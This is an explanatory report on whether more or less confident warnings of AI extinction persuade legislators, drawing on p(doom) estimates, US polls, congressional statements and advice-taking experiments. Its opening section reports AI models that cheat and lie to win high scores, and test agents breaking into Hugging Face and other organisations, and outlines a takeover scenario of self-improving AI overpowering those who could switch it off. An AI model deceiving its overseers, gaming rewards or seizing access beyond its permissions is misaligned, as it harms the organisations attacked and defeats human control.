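# How expressed confidence affects legislators' response to warnings of AI extinction

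## What does it mean to warn of AI extinction confidently?

Since 2023, campaigners, scientists and the heads of several AI companies have told legislators that advanced AI could kill every human being. They disagree about how certain to sound. Some give a percentage and call it a guess, while others say flatly that everyone will die if companies carry on as they are. No known trial has sent legislators more and less confident versions of the same extinction warning. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on how people take advice, experiments on politicians and officials, tests of AI risk messages on the general public, and campaigners' own records of their meetings. Using this evidence requires specifying what "confident" means, because people in this debate apply the word to at least four different things.

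### The warning and the case for it

The best-known version of the warning is one sentence, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center, a non-profit in San Francisco, published it on 30 May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei). No leader of Meta did. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people find the most severe risks hard to talk about, and the organisers hoped to "open up discussion". The sentence gives no probability or date and proposes no particular measure, which is probably why people who would have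 disagreed about all three could sign it.

Extinction here means the death of all humans. The feared cause is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the argument starts with how developers make such systems. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Mounk that engineers understand the process that tunes trillions of numbers inside a model but not the result, so when a model threatens somebody, there is no faulty line of code to find and fix. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) republished lectures in which Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the method that trains chatbots on human feedback, argued that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach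 a model to cheat more cleverly.

If AI then takes over the research that improves AI, each gain speeds up the next, and capabilities could run far past human level before anyone has learned to control them. Competition discourages developers from waiting. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A system with its own aims and superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion and weapon design might then overpower the people who could switch it off. Christiano's main example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He says it ran much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents weren't trying to take over.

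Critics mostly dispute the last steps toward extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, said in the same report that making a lethal virus takes so many delicate physical steps that the attempt would more likely fail. Others complain that speculative futures draw attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Bengio chairs, describes how humans could lose control of AI but cautions that experts differ widely on how likely this is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026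 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Losing control of AI would not necessarily kill everyone, and some of those who warn about it don't claim that it would. Christiano says in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* that after a permanent loss of control "most people could die".

### What the numbers are numbers of

A personal estimate of the risk is known as p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and pointed out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. People quote these figures side by side, though few of them refer to the same event. Several people who are asked for a p(doom) dislike the question. Amodei told an interviewer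 "I really hate that term", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind called such estimates "just guessing" and would say only that the risk was "not zero", as Basir (2026) reported in *Can AI cause human extinction?*. Christiano said that any figure expresses a subjective opinion, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

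| Speaker | Stated probability | Of what | By when, or on what condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | next 30 years | Basir |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | over 10% | AI killing all humans | within a decade | CBS News |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things going "really, really badly" | no date | Axios |
| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | 15% | catastrophic loss of control | within three years | Infobae |
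| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | about even | AI takeover | if developers build AI as fast as they can | Wiblin |
| Nate Soares | "most likely outcome" | everybody dying | if anyone builds superintelligence | Mounk |

Amodei's 25% answered a question about the destruction of humanity, but his wording also covers milder disasters. Soares's claim is conditional on superintelligence arriving, so someone could agree with him about what it would do and still quote a number close to Hinton's. For example, someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving this decade, and extinction an 80% chance if it does, puts the overall risk from that source at 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Sources can also differ on what a figure measures. Basir applies Hinton's 10–20% to extinction, whereas NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* applies it to catastrophic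 harm, and a legislator may see only one of the two.

### Probability, confidence, bluntness and request

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one, as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported. What he asked for was caution. Boiled down, the message is something like "Nobody knows, but perhaps there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, so be careful." Each of these invented sentences changes one feature of it and leaves the rest alone:

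- "Nobody knows, but perhaps there is a 60% chance that AI kills everyone, so be careful." The stated probability has gone up.
- "I am certain the chance that AI kills everyone is about 10%, so be careful." The number is the old one, and the expressed confidence, meaning how sure the speaker sounds, has gone up.
- "Nobody knows, but perhaps there is a 10% chance that AI closes the human chapter, so be careful." The bluntness, meaning how directly the speaker names extinction, has gone down.
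- "Nobody knows, but perhaps there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, so ban superintelligence." The speaker now requests a much stronger measure.

A person can be certain that a risk is 10%, just as insurers are quite sure of their low figures for house fires. A confident speaker can also be less alarmed than an unsure one. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0%, while Hinton, as NDTV Profit notes, calls his own 10–20% figure more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate.

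Speakers can also express different levels of confidence in different claims. Hinton was unsure of 10%, yet he told the BBC it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He has since said that he is not predicting anything and uses the number only to convey that the danger is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Guardian*. Listeners may well take the number as a measurement anyway. Huang evidently did, or chose to. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said of such figures, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but people outside hear something closer to an aircraft maker's head of safety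 giving one-in-ten odds that its next generation of planes ends in catastrophe.

Warnings that use words instead of numbers can still be ambiguous. In November 2026 Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Two months earlier, he had given a 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control over the same span. He may have become more pessimistic in between. But "high" can also mean 15% to a speaker who finds that risk intolerable and well over half to a listener.

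Bluntness also varies independently of the size of the request. The 2023 statement names extinction outright, but its only request is that the risk be made a priority. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that it was "not acceptable" to deploy dangerous models that could evade human control. That is a firm demand, but the passage quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* doesn't mention extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, is at the far end of both scales and wants a complete stop to the training of superhuman systems. A speaker can also be blunt or vague about the request itself. "Make companies publish their safety tests" is blunt and small, whereas "we may need to rethink this whole path" is vague and might be enormous.

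In practice, hedging, or qualifying a claim with doubts, ranges or softer wording, makes these features hard to separate. A campaigner who replaces "kill everyone" with "cause serious harm" is being less blunt but is also making a different and more probable claim. If a legislator then responds better, it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement.

### The person on the receiving end

The most detailed description of lawmakers' working conditions comes from a campaigner, so it should be read with some care. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* draws on meetings with UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a group that lobbies for limits on the most advanced AI systems. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish,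 Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had two to four, and some members of the House of Lords had none. García Martínez estimates that around 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. That figure is an impression rather than a survey result, and parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting may not be typical. The staff numbers are easier to trust, but they do not apply to the US Congress, where offices are larger.

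Legislators also have little time. ControlAI's briefings lasted 45 minutes, and parliamentarians receive more correspondence than they can handle. Several told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about the benefits of AI. A legislator has to rank the subject against many others, usually considering what constituents care about. Anyone who backs a campaign must also be able to explain why, in their own words, to colleagues and the public.

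These conditions probably change the effect of a confident warning. A legislator who cannot check the reasoning has to rely on other signs, such as who is speaking and how sure they sound. Often a staffer hears the warning first and passes on a shortened version that keeps "10%" but may drop "nobody really knows". A claim the legislator will repeat in public must also be defensible against an opponent who gives Huang's reply. The warning therefore has to be both simple enough to remember and modest enough to defend, and these requirements can conflict.

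### From an opened email to a vote

"Persuasion" covers a string of outcomes here, which run roughly in this order:

1. Somebody in the office opens the message.
2. The office replies or agrees to a meeting.
3. The legislator or a staffer understands the argument and remembers it afterwards.
4. The legislator comes to think the risk likelier or graver than before.
5. The issue rises in salience, meaning its rank among the problems the legislator thinks important.
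6. The legislator takes a public stance, a named and published show of support for a statement or measure.
7. The legislator spends effort on it, for instance by asking a question in the chamber or introducing a bill.
8. The legislator votes for a measure.

Early outcomes are the easiest to count, but a message that does well on them can do badly on later ones. Suppose a mild subject line gets 20 of 100 offices to open an email and half of those agree to meet, while an alarming one gets 40 of 100 to open it and a quarter of those agree. Each line produces ten meetings, but researchers who counted only openings would conclude that the alarming one was twice as effective.

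A pleasant meeting is weak evidence too, because parliamentarians are polite and, as García Martínez observes, will not say that a briefing wasted their time. García Martínez advises watching for actions instead, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to sponsor an event, and warns that a dense argument can persuade in the moment but be forgotten soon after. Even legislators who stay convinced may not make the issue a priority. They can accept a 10% risk of extinction and still spend the week on housing because that is what voters write to them about.

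Taking a public stance is politically riskier than agreeing in private, because opponents can quote it. It is still less risky than voting for a bill that industry opposes, and some legislators may sign a general statement mainly to get the subject discussed. Whether they then vote for a bill also depends on things a warning doesn't control, including the bill's text, the wishes of party leaders and whether the bill reaches a vote at all. A legislator might also vote to restrain AI companies without ever believing the extinction warning. Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres well before extinction entered the mainstream conversation, and a legislator could vote for restraint for those reasons.

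## How worried are the public and legislators, and does one move the other?

When pollsters raise the subject, most Americans say they are worried that AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer treat AI as a voting issue. Members of Congress have talked publicly about extinction since 2023, though much of what they say about AI concerns China, jobs and data centres. The polls and hearings show what voters and legislators already think, but none tested how confident a warning should sound. A few experiments on politicians, all about subjects other than AI, give some idea of whether voters' views influence the people they elect.

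### What Americans tell pollsters

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University called randomly generated phone numbers and asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* reports that the poll reached 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Most respondents (86%) would also require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

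The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled adults in the same week. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

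Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five surveys from the same year for Our World in Data. All five found more negative than positive views. Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned or more excited; 52% said more concerned and 9% said more excited. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about AI's effect on society; 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good". The other three surveys, by Gallup, Quinnipiac and the Annenberg Public Policy Center, had between 1,320 and 3,270 respondents.

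Pew has repeated its question since 2021, which makes it the best guide to change. The Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. ChatGPT's spread and the first prominent extinction warnings both came around the time of that jump, so the trend cannot separate their effects. The share then stayed between 50% and 52% through three more years of warnings. However, the question is about daily life, so people could have grown more afraid of extinction without changing their answers. Pew also finished its 2026 interviews before the Hugging Face break-in that July.

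### How the question shapes the answer

"Concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that people may use it to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of killing everyone can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. Roser takes the 73% as people who believe there is a risk to humanity's survival, which is fair as long as nobody assumes they think the risk is large.

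Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults online in April 2023, partly to see how much different questions would change the results of other recent polls. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that Public First used a different scale when it polled 2,064 adults online for Politico in September 2026. The questions below all concern AI destroying or threatening humanity, and the share of respondents who were worried ranges from 4% to 73%.

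| Pollster and date | Question | Worried answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring 2023 | How concerned are you that AI might end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned | Rethink Priorities |
| YouGov, spring 2023 | How likely is AI to cause extinction? (no time limit) | 44% very or somewhat likely | Rethink Priorities |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely is it within 50 years? | 22% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
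| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely is it within 10 years? | 9% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Which cause of human extinction is the likeliest? | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war | Rethink Priorities |
| Public First, September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Blaze |
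| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University |

In the spring of 2023, the share of respondents who thought extinction reasonably likely fell from 44% to 9% when a pollster set a ten-year limit and relabelled the answers. YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% are not reliable evidence that fear of extinction has risen by 27 points in three years, because the two polls differ in wording, sampling and interview method. Some of the rise is probably real, but there is no good way to tell how much.

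Poll results depend as much on the answers offered as on the question. When Pew offers "equally concerned and excited", 37% choose it. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that on some AI questions around a fifth of people will say "not sure" if they have the option. A poll that makes everyone choose a side counts these people as supporters or opponents.

Support for halting AI depends heavily on which other options a poll offers. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults backed an immediate pause until developers prove that it is safe. A year later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports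 that very few of the 2,051 adults CBS polled that same month wanted to stop AI completely. Many people evidently accept a pause when it is the only restraint offered but prefer a milder one when they have the choice. Advocates and opponents of a pause can therefore both give legislators accurate figures for its support, even though one figure is about twice the other.

Poll findings on how groups of voters differ are even less reliable. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll said "too fast", against 60% of those over 60. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) had found the reverse four months earlier, with 64% of adults under 30 giving that answer against 79% of those aged 65 and over. A staffer could therefore tell a legislator that young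 voters are more worried than older ones, or less worried, depending on which poll the staffer used.

### Why so much worry wins so few votes

AI does not dominate elections, though one might expect it to if one adult in six really thought it was almost certain to destroy humanity. Before the November 2026 midterms, 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy and 68% for healthcare, according to the Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked 11th of 16 issues. Even the 44% may overstate AI's importance to voters, because respondents could call as many issues "very important" as they liked.

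Much of the public's worry is about human misuse of AI and the economy rather than extinction. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents harming it on their own. When voters have to pick the greater worry, they lean toward economic disruption over loss of human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. In GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), Eurasia Group analyst Noah Daponte-Smith said he expected AI to be "background music" in 2026 that made people more anxious about the economy.

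A pollster's question also prompts people to think about something they rarely consider otherwise. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72% said they worried about AI's harms only a little or not at all in daily life, in the same spring that nearly half of YouGov's respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. The people who did worry were mostly those who expected AI to do more harm than good, while belief in extinction was a weaker predictor of worry. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, for example, brought up *The Terminator* and its killer robots when he spoke to the Los Angeles Times, but he named the loss of trucking jobs, including his own, as his main concern and said he had no way to control where AI goes.

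Party competition gives voters little to act on either. Pointer notes that 23% of the AP-NORC sample said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither. Voters who see no difference between the candidates cannot vote on the issue, however frightened they are. In ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, the political scientist Matt Levendusky says the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do" and that whichever party convinces it will be rewarded.

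An individual legislator currently loses few votes by ignoring extinction risk, but could lose more by supporting local data centres. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike leaders who support building data centres nearby, and only 8% like leaders who do.

### What legislators say on the record

Congress was hearing about the risk of extinction from AI by 2023. That July, Bengio, Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Amodei's most concrete warning was that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. In December Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, gathered senators, researchers and executives for a closed "Insight Forum" on guarding against doomsday scenarios. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, was one of the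 sceptics there.

Legislators raised the subject again, more forcefully, in June 2025, at a House hearing on competition with China. According to *Congress asks better questions*, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a rogue AI army. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a government might lose control of its own systems and so create an independent superintelligence. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, said he suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across cognitive tasks.) The article describes the hearing as encouraging but notes a similar burst of attention in the spring of 2023.

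In April 2026, members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable where they raised worries about sensitive government data in chatbots, pornographic deepfakes and AI's energy use. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded Omaar's think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

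By September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was proposing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the AI race, The Blaze reported.

Striking remarks at hearings come from the members who choose to talk. *What Washington says about AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tried to cover every member of Congress. Its author used one AI model to search for each member's public statements and another to score how seriously the member took AGI and how much they feared for humanity. About 20 members took AGI seriously, while the search found no substantial statement on AI from 151. The author calls the scores noisy and spot-checked only some of them. Members who have said nothing publicly may still take AGI seriously, so the 20 are best read as the members who have said so in public.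 By the author's descriptions, about seven of them are mostly or wholly concerned with a race against China rather than with extinction.

The quotations in that post are more useful than the scores because some members give their reasons. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said that as long as thoughtful people such as Hinton worry about the end of humanity, Congress cannot ignore it, even at odds of one in a thousand. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, said that people who helped create the technology call it an existential threat and "we might want to listen". Neither needs a speaker to be certain. Beyer's reasoning would still hold if the speaker hedged heavily about the odds, as long as the speaker seemed thoughtful and the risk did not fall to nothing. But both legislators are unusually receptive, and a colleague who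 doubts the whole idea may need more persuading.

### How AI became a party issue

For a while AI was one of the few subjects the parties agreed on. In 2024 House leaders set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site, sorted 256 members in 2026 by their statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats seemed generally critical. Fewer than 15% of either party seemed to take the opposite view.

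In Mathur's interviews, Republicans talked about beating China and limiting government interference, a view hardened by President Trump's opposition to strict regulation. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that the president's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Democrats talked about jobs, the cost of data centres and concentrated wealth. These disputes are about regulation in general and would divide the parties even if every member agreed about extinction. The LessWrong post found no clear partisan split in how seriously members took AGI, although most of those who sounded most worried about humanity's survival were Democrats.

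Legislators' recorded positions depend partly on how they present their views. When Mathur emailed members to check the labels, communications staff for several Democrats anxiously called or wrote to say that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min of California had told the April roundtable that he feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI. His office now sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and also mentioned its risks, and Mathur moved him to "mixed". Her first version had listed about a dozen more Democrats as critical. A researcher who counts public stances would have recorded a change in Min's views within a few months, though perhaps only his audience had changed.

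Voters are less divided by party than their representatives. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and around one in ten in either party was more excited than concerned. Yet most Republican members of Congress who have taken a position are upbeat. The comparison is rough because Mathur's categories and Pew's question measure different things, but the gap is wide. Part of the reason may be that Republican members risk less by disagreeing with their voters, since only 34% of voters who back Republican candidates call AI very important to their vote, compared with 54% of those who back Democrats.

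Politicians may also influence voters. An earlier poll quoted by GZERO Media, which offered the same choice between concern and excitement, found concern at 51% in one party and 50% in the other. By June 2026 the gap was seven points. Democratic voters may have followed Democratic politicians, reacted against a technology that Trump had embraced, or simply worried more about jobs. The gap is still small, but if it keeps growing, legislators may start to see extinction warnings as the other party's talking point, whatever their tone.

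### Do voters' views move legislators?

The best direct test of whether public opinion moves legislators comes from New Mexico. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed more than 10,000 people across the state before a 2008 vote on a spending proposal, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Because they were chosen at random, the information itself must have caused the difference. The study also measured actual votes rather than replies or meetings.

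How far this carries over to extinction risk is uncertain. New Mexico's legislators got local numbers on a decision they were about to make, about something voters could easily picture. The AI polls are national, and few of them cover a particular bill. A member who hears that 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival still wouldn't know from that how their own district wants them to vote. Members who follow the news may also know the figure already, and the New Mexico trial worked by giving legislators information they didn't have.

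Legislators can be badly wrong about their voters, which leaves room for such corrections. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) used 3,765 surveys of state legislators and candidates from 2012 and 2014. They found that politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies on the issues studied. One likely reason is that conservatives contacted them more. If members also judge opinion on AI by who writes, calls and visits, they could underestimate how many of their voters want regulation. They could also err in the other direction, since the angriest callers in many districts may be people fighting a data centre.

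Expertise can make politicians less responsive to voters. *The Expertise Curse*, by Miguel Pereira and Patrik Öhberg, reports two experiments with Swedish politicians. In one, politicians with more expertise in a policy area were more likely to dismiss appeals from voters who disagreed with them, and less willing to accept that most voters might hold the opposing view. In the other, politicians who were led to feel more expert became more confident. Few members of Congress are experts on AI, so on this evidence most should be fairly open to hearing what voters think. Exceptions include Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s. Briefing members in depth might create more exceptions, because those who learn enough to accept or reject the case for extinction risk may keep their view even when voters disagree or lose interest.

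### What else could have changed their minds

When a legislator becomes more worried after hearing from campaigners, the change may partly be a response to improvements in AI over the same months. Many members worried openly about Anthropic's Mythos model at the April 2026 roundtable, soon after the company announced that it would restrict the model to selected customers because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. That decision gave legislators something more concrete to respond to than a forecast.

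OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and agents from major firms breached other companies, research institutions and several government agencies in the months around it, according to Pointer. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that by September members of both parties were floating proposals amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their models. The public's overall view of AI hardly changed in the same period. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March, and 53% did in September. If the incidents did change legislators' minds, they probably did so directly rather than through a sharp rise in public alarm, although a question about daily life is an imprecise way to detect such a rise.

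Political spending on AI mostly pushes legislators toward light regulation. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that AI investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms to elect friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the spending "obviously affects members of Congress". This makes it harder to judge a warning by its results, because a legislator may find the case convincing but keep quiet to avoid a well-funded opponent. Meanwhile, constituents are making more demands about AI, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026), and 65% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that they opposed a data centre in their community.

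Legislators faced nearly all of these pressures at once in September 2026. The cyber incidents were recent, current and former Anthropic employees were warning that AI could kill everyone, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and an election was weeks away. Because these pressures overlapped and were not randomly assigned, no before-and-after comparison from that month can isolate the effect of a warning, let alone the effect of its tone.

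Members' own explanations are also evidence, though people often misjudge what changed their minds and politicians have reasons to give a flattering account. Foster said he had become much more worried over five years because of an analogy with evolution, in which many successful organisms survive by deception. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that the more he learned about AI, the more he wondered whether humankind would have been better off without it, but that the race was on regardless. Magaziner credited his colleague Nancy Pelosi. When he asked her in 2023 what she hoped to do after stepping down as leader of the House Democrats, she told him that AI was the most important issue Congress was going to face.

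## When do listeners believe a confident speaker?

Seth Magaziner could weigh Nancy Pelosi's remark about AI against her decades in Congress. A legislator who hears an extinction warning from a visiting scientist or campaigner rarely has such a record to go on, and may judge the speaker partly by how sure they sound. In experiments on advice, sounding sure helps speakers as long as listeners cannot check their claims, and hurts them once listeners learn of a mistake. The participants were mostly students and online workers who judged stock tips, witnesses and baseball forecasts. None of the experiments involved legislators or AI, so legislators may respond differently to extinction warnings.

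### The confidence heuristic

When people cannot check a claim, they often assume that a more confident speaker knows more and is right more often. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It has some basis, since people who know a subject do tend to be surer of their answers, though the link can be weak. However, anyone can sound sure, and some jobs require it. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) opens with a story about the basketball executive Daryl Morey's job interview at the consulting firm McKinsey. The interviewers complained that his opinions were not certain enough. They told him that clients were paying half a million dollars a year, so consultants had to be sure of what they said.

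The heuristic gets its name from *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004). In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The extreme adviser always predicted the same direction but with about 15 points more confidence, for example 80% instead of 65%. According to the description of the design in *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisers were right about the direction in the same 18 of 24 forecasts. The students still tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. The adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable they thought the adviser was and, in the third experiment, how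 many correct forecasts they believed the adviser had made.

The preference has other possible explanations. An 80% forecast is easier to act on than a 65% one, so the students may have just liked clear advice. The adviser who said 80% also looked closer to the truth each time a stock rose, and only a student who kept track of the whole series could have noticed the overconfidence. The students had little reason to keep track because they had no money at stake. The 15-point gap is also small compared with those in the AI debate, where estimates of doom run from Hinton's 10–20% to Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Listeners who miss mild overconfidence might well notice it when it is extreme.

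Politicians may also like clear advice for practical reasons. An economist who prepares population projections for local councils writes in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022) that planners usually want a single number for each year, partly because uncertainty is hard to explain to the elected members who decide. This is one person's experience, but a staffer who has only a few minutes to brief a legislator is in a similar position.

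### What a mistake does to a confident witness

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that a mistake can lose a confident speaker more credibility than an uncertain one. In one of the paper's two experiments, 103 people read conflicting testimony about a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They first found the confident witness more credible, but after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about their own activities earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible.

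Both witnesses had made a mistake, so accuracy alone cannot explain the reversal. The researchers suggest that listeners judge calibration. A witness who was unsure about the detail that turned out to be wrong seemed to know the limits of their memory, while the confident witness did not. In *The benefits of knowing what you know*, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) ran two more experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses, and again neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. They propose that listeners presume confidence is justified until they get evidence about the speaker, and then rely on that evidence.

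The most important finding for AI warnings is that listeners judged the rest of a witness's testimony by a mistake that had nothing to do with the accident. The researchers, quoted in The Psychologist, warn that "the thirteenth stroke of the clock will cast the other twelve in doubt". A scientist who confidently gives a legislator the wrong date for some AI milestone could lose credibility on extinction as well, even if the two claims rest on different evidence. But participants read about invented cases, and a legislator who has known a scientist for years may be more forgiving.

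### When checking is free, impossible or costly

The students in the stock experiments still favoured overconfidence after learning how each forecast turned out, whereas the people who read about the car accident turned against it. Sah and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how easily listeners could judge a speaker's accuracy, so they varied how easy this was.

In the first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of strangers from photographs of the head and shoulders. After each guess, they received an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could then revise their own. Better guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. Some advisers were on average 95% confident and others 30%. At each confidence level, some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Participants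 saw the true weight each time.

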